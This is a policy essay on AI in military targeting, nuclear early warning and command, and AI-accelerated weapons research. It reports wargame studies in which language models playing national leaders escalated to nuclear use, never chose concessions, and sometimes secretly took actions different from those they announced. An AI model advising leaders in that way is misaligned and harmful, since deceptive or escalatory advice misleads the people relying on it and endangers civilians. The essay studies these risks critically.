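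Cooper maintains that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, found in June that the country had achieved none of Trump's stated goals. Both may be right about different things. Maven helps commanders destroy listed targets, but it cannot predict whether the enemy will give up once those targets are gone. Overconfidence that destroying targets will bring a quick victory might fade, though. Trump has acknowledged that the war probably contributed to his party's midterm losses, so the next president may be slower to expect one.

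### How speed might help

Better information can prevent mistakes as well as cause them. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had no AI, and investigators blamed human error under overwhelming pressure. Software that combined the available data quickly and clearly might have helped them.

Michael Conley, who heads the US Air Force's special operations command, credits AI with cutting the time needed to warn aircrews of a threat during the Iran war from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an air force officer, cites this as evidence that speed can protect people as well as kill them, but she still wants analysts who know when to question the AI's output.

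AI could also do much of the checking. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person. If it flagged 5 per cent of the first day's 1,000 targets, people would have 50 to examine, which would take one team 25 hours instead of 500. This is the best answer to the worry that armed forces now find targets faster than they can check them. But Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He also thinks checking results after a strike is more important than settling whether a person or a machine made the decision.

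Planners can also make careful decisions long before a fast attack. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, praises Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, because planners had made the decisive choices years in advance. It contrasts this with the AI-accelerated war of 2026. But preparation helps only if the information stays current, and the naval building at Minab had also been on file for years.

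Others argue that speed deters. A speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor, said that a system that can cut the time between finding and striking a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. A country that expects to lose its air defences and command posts in a day has good reason not to start a war.

Deterrence, however, depends on what the other side believes. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells Horowitz's imagined version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which American warships fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade. The threat could be very effective if Moscow believed that nobody could call off the attack, but Washington would have trouble proving that nobody could, and a malfunction could start a war. Adversaries have less reason to doubt Maven, because the United States has now struck 13,000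 targets with its help.

That demonstration could lead a nuclear-armed rival to avoid a conventional war with the United States, which would be good for stability. But it could also lead the rival to disperse its missiles earlier and prepare to launch them sooner, in case a war came anyway.

### The limits of the Iranian case

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so American leaders could kill its head of state without risking nuclear retaliation. Nobody knows whether they would order a similar attack on Russia or China, or how either country would respond. The war also gives no evidence about crisis stability, which depends on whether an opponent under such an attack would launch its nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them.

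The war also did not show how well AI targeting works against an enemy with comparable technology. China could use its own AI to attack American bases just as quickly, or feed false data to American sensors. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of its targets because the rest are camouflaged. Many of the targets in Iran were fixed sites that American intelligence had been able to study for years.

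Even for the Iran war, the public cannot tell whether AI made strikes more or less accurate, because nobody has published what share of strikes were mistaken with and without Maven.

The May 2025 clash between India and Pakistan was much smaller than the Iran war, but both countries have nuclear weapons and both tried to avoid escalation. In that respect, it is a closer guide to a war between nuclear powers, which might therefore choose to fight much more slowly than their software would allow.

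## AI in nuclear warning and command

Unlike leaders fighting a conventional war, a government that detects incoming nuclear missiles cannot slow events down, because the missiles' flight time limits how long it has to decide on a response. AI might give leaders a few more minutes to think and clearer information about what is happening, but it might also lead them to mistake a false alarm for a real attack.

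### From alert to launch order

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the American system would respond to a large missile attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines, and ground radars then pick up the missiles in flight. Officers discuss the evidence in a series of conferences that link warning centres, military commanders and the president. The president confirms his identity with codes from a card and chooses among prepared options. The Pentagon turns the order into a short coded message and sends it by several routes, including very-low-frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message, and no one can act on it alone.

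According to Hays, an intercontinental attack might give 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and some other attacks only a few minutes. The table shows a rough timetable for a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive, with illustrative times for each step.

| Minutes after launch | Step | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect the engines' heat | Tell a launch from a reflection of the sun |
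| 2–12 | Radars confirm the missiles and officers assess the attack | Combine sensor data and summarise intelligence |
| 12–20 | The president hears the options and decides | Propose options and predict the enemy's reaction |
| 20–25 | The order goes out and crews launch | Route messages around jammed or damaged links |
| 30 | The missile lands | |

In this example the president has eight minutes to decide, and would have 13 if AI cut the first two steps from 12 minutes to seven. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that using AI in early warning could allow slower and more careful thought by speeding up detection. But a submarine missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away arrives in about 14 minutes, and the steps other than the decision take 17. Even if AI saved five minutes, the president would have only about two minutes to decide.

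The United States might not launch on warning. It keeps its plans vague so that an enemy cannot know whether it would fire before the first warhead landed, soon afterwards, or once the attack was over.

### Why most alarms would be false

Early-warning software looks for an event that has never happened. Suppose a country's sensors register 1,000 suspicious but harmless events a year, such as fires, space launches and reflections of the sun, and a real attack comes once a century. Suppose also that the software recognises 99.9 per cent of attacks and mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack. Over a century it will raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. The chance that any given alarm is real is:

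**true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)**

If warning software judges 99.9 per cent of events correctly, and harmless events outnumber attacks by 100,000 to one, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Only 1 alarm in 101, or about 1 per cent, will therefore signal an attack.

| Warning system | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, wrong about 1 harmless event in 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
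| One detector, wrong about 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree, each wrong about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| The same two, if a tenth of one's false alarms also fool the other | 10 | 9% |

Adding a second, independent detector helps far more than making the first one ten times better. The American system already requires warning from at least two independent kinds of sensor. Using AI to merge satellite and radar data into a single judgement could remove much of this protection, because one software flaw might cause it to misread both. The United States is also adding many cheaper satellites that have not passed the strict certification required of its older warning satellites, and Hays asks how much weight to give their data.

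Officers can also stop a false alarm partway through the process. In 1979 an error with a training tape caused a false warning in the American system. Officers held a conference to assess the threat but did not go on to the next level, a missile attack conference.

An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, because an attack is more likely then. At 1,000 suspicious events a year, the first detector in the table raises about 0.003 false alarms a day. If leaders think there is a 1 per cent chance of attack that day, they should consider an alarm about 78 per cent likely to be real. But if the true chance of attack is 1 in 10,000, the alarm is less than 4 per cent likely to be real. Leaders who overestimate this chance will therefore believe false alarms, even with very good sensors.

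The Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief that Washington was aggressive. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. A language model that summarised intelligence for a frightened government could reinforce its fears in the same way.

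Engineers can measure how often warning software raises false alarms, because harmless events happen every day. But without data from real attacks, they can't test whether it would miss one, and as Horowitz points out, they have to train it on simulated data. An enemy might also hack the software or feed it false signals.

### The officer who doubted the computer

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a computer error was more likely and correctly reported a malfunction. His superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody knows how close the incident came to causing a war. But they would have had very little time to work out that the alarm was false.

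Although Oko did not use machine learning, the incident matters for AI because the last safeguard that night was a person willing to disbelieve a computer. A military that trusted its software completely might cut the number of watch officers, or its officers might stop questioning the software. In experiments that Horowitz cites, people monitoring a system did worse with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid than with none. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. More reliable software could make this problem worse, because officers who go years without seeing a false alarm get no practice in doubting the system.

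Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about the right amount. Too little trust is also dangerous. If software could recognise a false warning that tired officers would believe, a military that refused to use it would run an unnecessary risk.

Training can help with both problems. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to be overconfident in it, and that greater knowledge and experience reduced the bias.

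### How other advances create pressure for automation

Horowitz argues that a government's willingness to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces will depend mainly on whether it expects those forces to survive an attack. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can question an alarm and wait, while one that fears a rival has found them has reason to adopt launch on warning, let lower-ranking commanders fire, or automate part of the launch. A breakthrough in sonar could therefore make a false alarm more dangerous even if the warning system had not changed.

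Suppose a country gets one false alarm a year. If it waits for explosions before retaliating, these alarms are unlikely to start a war. If it adopts launch on warning and its leaders would act on one false alarm in 1,000, the chance of an accidental launch within 50 years is about 5 per cent. If fear or haste makes them act on one in 100, the chance is about 40 per cent.

By this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz suggests that a dictator who distrusts his own soldiers might also like automation because it leaves fewer people who could disobey a launch order.

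There are good reasons to doubt that many governments will go this far. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test them strictly. Leaders usually want to keep their options open in a crisis, and a system that might fire against their wishes would limit them. Horowitz takes these objections seriously and acknowledges that the evidence cannot yet settle the question.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it would use radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Most accounts say the system would then fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether Moscow ever fully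 deployed it.

Perimeter was partly stabilising. A Soviet leader who trusted it had less need to launch on warning, because the country could retaliate even if he was killed. But if the sensors and the communications link failed together, an officer in a bunker could have had to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for the United States to build a similar system with AI. They argue that hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave leaders too little time to respond. The problem is real, but a command network with more backups would also make retaliation more certain, without handing the decision to software.

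### Threats that a machine would carry out

Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but a government could also use automation to frighten a rival into giving way. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared this kind of confrontation to two drivers racing towards each other, one of whom can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. An automated launch system might make the threat believable in the same way, because it would launch regardless of the retaliation that would follow.

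Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read one of two versions of an explicit nuclear threat. In one, Putin kept control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system would automatically launch at least one if it detected a NATO attack. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked despite the warning, and said whether Britain should take part in the attack.

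| Sample | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant effect (0.56 points) | About 9 points lower |

Respondents to the first survey read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the two later surveys, which made them harder tests. In the first survey, automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. The members of Parliament saw no significant difference in that risk.

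In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. But the politicians, whose views matter most, did not find automated threats more credible. They thought nuclear use about equally likely whether or not the threat was automated, at just under 40 per cent, yet they were less willing to defy an automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down.

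The experiment also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in practice, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that it could not switch the system off again. The results therefore suggest a modest temptation to automate, but they don't show that the tactic would work.

### Language models in simulated crises

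Armed forces are more likely to ask AI for advice than to let it launch missiles, so researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

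In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much longer test. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, which could be different. They had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one.

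At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95 per cent of the games. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed off after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that simulated accidents escalated to all-out war.

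Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 meant tactical nuclear use and 1,000 meant all-out war. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

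These results cannot predict how likely a nuclear war is or what a president would do. The games had winners, players were sometimes told that an opportunity might not come again, and no lives were at stake. There were only 21 games, and AI companies have since released newer models. Payne did not have people play the same game, so the 95 per cent figure has no direct human comparison. In Schneider and colleagues' wargames, about 8 per cent of the human teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, but each team wrote only one plan for that scenario, while Payne's models played for up to 40 turns.

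The simulations are more useful as a warning about how to test an AI adviser. GPT-5.2 looked cautious until it faced a deadline, and a missile warning always comes with one. A military that tested a model only on unhurried scenarios could badly misjudge the advice it would give during an attack. The absence of concessions in the simulations also matters, because even a president with full control of the launch decision can choose only from the options he sees. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will receive algorithm-generated menus of options that leave out creative solutions.

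Researchers have begun to widen the tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

### What the Pentagon is doing

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in nuclear command brought both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), they judged that this use of AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, including the use of AI to protect command networks from hackers.

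The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in March that AI was "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was talking about analysing large amounts of data, so the statement is compatible with Hays's report that the United States has made no explicit decision to use AI at the critical points of the launch process.

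Some uses of AI could make nuclear warning and command safer. Schwartz and Horowitz note that some researchers, including Scharre and Depp (2024), expect AI to make early warning more accurate. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile paths in cluttered data. Hays adds that clearer warning data could leave time for longer discussions with more people. AI could also keep messages moving when an enemy jams or damages communication links, which would make retaliation more certain. But Hays rates this use as a medium risk because automatic rerouting might accidentally bypass an important point in the chain.

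### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Horowitz lists these four countries as having made such commitments, but not Russia. Scharre and Depp call the agreement with China "a valuable first step". It was unusual because the two governments agree on little else about nuclear weapons.

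Later steps have added little that is binding. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards or the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order. An international commission on military AI proposed legally binding limits in 2025. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. No further commitment appears in the published accounts of the Shenzhen summit.

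The Arms Control Association considers human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to hold each other to it. The Soviet Perimeter system might have met a requirement for human control, since an officer in the bunker would have made the final decision. American policy is broader on paper, requiring a human "in the loop" both for actions critical to informing the president's decision and for those that carry it out. But an officer who has two minutes to read an AI summary and pass it on would also meet this requirement.

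A promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision does not limit other military uses of AI. China and the United States could keep their 2024 agreement and still use AI to hunt each other's submarines, track missile launchers and break into command networks. Each of these uses could make the other side fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so find automation more attractive. Horowitz notes that the governments most worried about their forces would be the least willing to sign a human-control agreement. Such an agreement would also be as hard to verify as a promise not to hack command networks.

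Horowitz also suggests an agreement to share information about autonomous military systems, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict between the American and Soviet navies. The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation. It also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This last change would do the most to make a false alarm less dangerous, but a government is unlikely to agree to it unless it is confident its missiles would survive an attack.

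## AI that speeds up weapons research

AI could also change the nuclear balance by helping engineers invent new weapons and sensors sooner. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Researchers would then make a century of progress in ten years, so by 2040 they would know what they would otherwise have learned by 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which are due to serve until about 2080. Before the last of them had gone on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years ahead of what the navy could have expected at the end of their service.

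The scenario depends heavily on the assumption that research speeds up tenfold. If the pace of research only doubled in 2030, scientists in 2040 would know what they would otherwise have known in 2050. The navy would face the resulting threat ten years early, but refits might be enough to deal with it. To reach the science of 2080 by 2040, research would have to go five times as fast.

Some experts expect a speed-up this large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Pruet and colleagues found much less agreement. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25,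 while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down, because researchers may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI can make good predictions with it.

Slow progress in weapons technology has probably helped keep the peace. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, describes a hypothetical in which the United States acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could spread out its forces, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to strike first. In reality, each part of the missile took long enough to develop that the other side could adapt.

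### Why a sudden shift is more dangerous than a slow one

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell showed why a country might prefer war to peaceful decline even if it understood its situation perfectly. Suppose country A is overtaking country B, and they are in dispute over something worth 1 in total, such as a territory. B's bargaining power is the share it can expect to win in talks, which depends on how well it would do in a war. A would rather avoid a war, so it can offer B a concession now. But A cannot credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger, because nobody could hold it to the promise. In a simplified form of the argument, B prefers war when:

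**expected loss of bargaining power in the next period > cost of war + what the rival can concede now**

Suppose B would lose 0.03 by going to war, and A can concede 0.02 each year. B will tolerate a drop in its bargaining power of up to 0.05 at a time. If its power falls by 0.01 a year for ten years, B stays at peace, because each year's concession more than makes up for that year's drop. If the same total drop of 0.10 happens all at once, B fights.

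Nuclear weapons raise the expected damage from war. If retaliation would do B damage of 10, ten times the value of the territory, even a 1 per cent chance of it adds 0.10 to the expected damage. B would then tolerate a sudden loss of up to 0.15, so a loss of 0.10 would no longer lead to war.

But B could lose far more than 0.10 if a breakthrough threatened its nuclear deterrent. If B expected to lose 0.50, it would attack whenever it put the chance of retaliation below 4.5 per cent. It might think retaliation that unlikely after a cyberattack on a data centre. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government might expect a limited attack on a rival's AI facilities not to escalate, and might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity.

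A leader with a temporary advantage has a similar problem. If A can find B's submarines this year but expects B to hide them again next year, A is about to lose bargaining power and has a reason to act first. The United States was in this position after 1945, when it had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not, but it did not attack. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not want another war, did not want to be seen as the aggressor, and thought the public would not tolerate such an attack. The model leaves out such restraints.

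It also assumes that both countries know how large the shift will be. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. B might attack because it wrongly expects to lose ground, or fail to notice that it is about to.

### Gradual, abrupt and "spiky" AI

Pruet and colleagues distinguish three ways AI might improve as countries put more resources into it. It might improve gradually, or it might improve abruptly, so that a small lead brings a decisive advantage. It might also be "spiky", with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as computer hacking.

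They compare gradual and abrupt progress in a simple contest between two countries. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep a rough balance, and the other country, which can never catch up, can attack the leader's AI or wait. The lagging country would lose more by attacking than by waiting if AI improves gradually, but an attack becomes more attractive if AI improves abruptly. The two cases correspond to losing 0.01 a year and losing 0.10 at once. Katzke and Futerman add that gradual progress gives other countries time to build comparable AI.

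The OpenAI paper does not analyze the spiky case in this contest, although that case is the closest of the three to the uneven progress that matters most for nuclear stability. The danger would depend on what the AI was good at. An AI that excelled only at designing decoys would help a country hide its missiles. But one that excelled only at picking out submarines in old sonar recordings could cause the sudden loss in the model, even if AI improved slowly everywhere else.

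Pruet and colleagues observe that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at about the same time. If that continues, most of the unevenness in weapons research may come from the physical work that follows the thinking.

### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes how a country with a large AI lead might overcome a rival's deterrent. Pimpale is the blogger who estimated that such a breakout would take two to five years. The paper lists six things an attacker would have to do.

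| What the attacker must do | How Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research could help |
|---|---|
| Stop the victim launching on warning | Submarine missiles on low paths, which could travel 2,000 km in 10 minutes, and hacking that makes warnings less believable |
| Find and sink missile submarines | Radar and lidar satellites to find them and underwater drones to follow them |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
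| Destroy silos | Faster and more accurate missiles |
| Intercept the missiles that survive | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons | Accurate warheads with very low yields, which might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

Pimpale argues that all of this is physically possible and that cost has prevented it. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If only one country had such AI, its costs would fall while its rival's stayed the same, which could reverse the cost-exchange ratio that now favours the country retaliating.

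He cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent, and production takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made everything except production ten times cheaper, total spending would fall to between 38 and 56 per cent of its old level, well short of a tenfold cut. Even if everything else cost nothing, production would have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper to reach a tenfold cut.

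Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, because the price of a component often reflects the engineering behind it. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This is a good argument for equipment made in small numbers, but it is weaker for a fleet of tens of thousands of interceptors, because the design cost per interceptor is already small.

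His plan for finding submarines is weaker still, because it relies on satellite radar and lidar, which Stefanick and Sanchez found far from adequate.

An attacker might need to find fewer weapons than this list suggests. Pimpale argues in an earlier essay that the most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their missile submarines in port. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the victim's leaders could respond, which Pimpale thinks would take at least 15 minutes. The obvious defence is to keep more launchers on the road and more submarines on patrol. That would cost money and make accidents more likely, but it would not require advanced AI.

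### How certain an attacker would have to be

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered the same argument on 80,000 Hours, though without naming Pimpale, and concluded that deterrence would probably survive, partly because better AI does not change the physics. Some targets are also easy to find but very hard to destroy. A command bunker 700 metres underground could survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew exactly where it was.

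A defender can use decoys and other cheap countermeasures without having AI as good as the attacker's, and the attacker has to see through all of them. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine officials telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on that claim, the president would have to risk the country on the belief that no countermeasure had fooled the system.

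Pimpale's list shows how demanding that bet would be. Leaving aside the taboo, if each of the five technical steps had a 95 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, all five would work only 77 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent overall, the attacker would need 99 per cent on each step. These figures slightly understate the attacker's chances, because missile defences could make up for some failures, but a single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

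The attacker also couldn't rehearse the full attack. A navy can practise following one submarine, but trying to follow all of a rival's submarines at once, or testing a program inside the rival's nuclear command network, might look like the start of a war. Simulations would help only as far as the attacker understood the real systems. Even cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry the prime minister's instructions in a "letter of last resort", which a commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

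Winter-Levy describes a disagreement among nuclear strategists over how much of an enemy's arsenal a first strike must destroy to be useful. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the other 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, long a part of American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On their view, AI could weaken stability well before it made a perfect strike possible.

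Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident if AI improves very quickly, because one side could then turn better AI into military advantage faster than the other can adapt. The slower country would be vulnerable for a time. Winter-Levy notes that a rival could see an attacker launching thousands of satellites or filling the ocean with sensors, and would have time to respond, but it might not notice that the attacker had become much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected.

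*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a gloomier conclusion about countries without advanced AI. It argues that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a country time, which helps only if the country can use it to improve its forces. China probably could, because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a large arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and the smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on others. This may be too pessimistic about Russia, since its scientists could use AI models that anyone can download, and many of the best countermeasures are simple.

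### Testing, building and deploying

Faster research does not make every part of a weapons programme faster. The time a programme takes is:

**years needed = years AI cannot shorten + (remaining years ÷ AI's speed-up)**

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole system. The table applies it to a programme that would take ten years without AI.

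| Share of the work that AI can speed up | Years needed if AI does that share ten times faster | Years needed if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

If AI can help with only 40 per cent of the work in a ten-year programme, it can save at most four years, even if it does that work instantly. To make the whole programme ten times faster, as in OpenAI's scenario, AI would have to speed up at least 90 per cent of the work.

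Testing is hard to speed up. Engineers who want to know how a new sonar performs in winter and summer have to wait for both seasons, unless they trust a simulation. Pimpale accepts that the pace of experiments would eventually limit the pace of research. Building a system also takes time. The Trump administration's optimistic schedule for the Golden Dome missile shield was three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers more than enough time for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished shield.

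Armed forces then have to learn to use what they receive. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI was like someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Rendall and colleagues cite similar doubts from Fearon and Paul Scharre, who stress that a brilliant idea still has to get through procurement and production.

AI could shorten these delays by running more tests in simulation, and better robots could speed up factories. But the delays will probably remain much shorter for hacking, codebreaking and analysing existing intelligence than for undersea sensors or missile shields. A general speed-up in research could therefore produce uneven progress.

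This would be worrying for crisis stability, because the advances that need the least construction are also the hardest for a rival to see. The defender's best responses may also be slow. A navy could adopt a better program for recognising submarine noise within months, while a quieter class of submarine takes decades to build. Until the new submarines arrive, the defender would have to rely on decoys, slower patrols and better-guarded waters.

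### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best measurements of a speed-up come from research on AI itself. The independent evaluator METR examined whether AI was helping Anthropic to build better AI (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026; summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied the company's internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

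METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

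This is strong evidence that AI can speed up research, but it doesn't show that the pace of weapons research has doubled. AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers and can often score the results automatically, so their work resembles the bottom rows of the table. Undersea sensing research is probably closer to the top. Even if its pace doubled from 2030, progress would fall far short of OpenAI's scenario.

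The acceleration may grow beyond twofold, however. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even then, the table suggests that the first military gains would come where physical work matters least.

METR's work also shows how hard it would be for a rival government to judge an AI lead. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Even people who have seen such evidence can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. A Chinese or Russian analyst would have much less evidence,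 and good reason to assume the worst.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep any country from seizing a decisive lead. If one country tried to build an AI with which it could dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. No country would try, because each would expect this response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

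In terms of the preventive-war model, sabotage gives the lagging country a much less destructive way than war to avoid a large loss of bargaining power. It might also persuade the leading country to slow down and negotiate. Both effects depend on the attack working and on the leading country not treating it as an act of war.

Critics doubt that sabotaging a rival's AI would work, among them Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they add that a government might take the risk if it could see that the rival's AI was improving explosively, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

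Sabotage is also harder to time than nuclear retaliation. A government retaliates after unmistakable nuclear explosions, but a saboteur has to act before the dangerous AI exists, based on an estimate of what it will be able to do. Pimpale thinks sabotage can succeed only early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader will already have trained the AI it needs. But early on, the project might look like any other commercial data centre.

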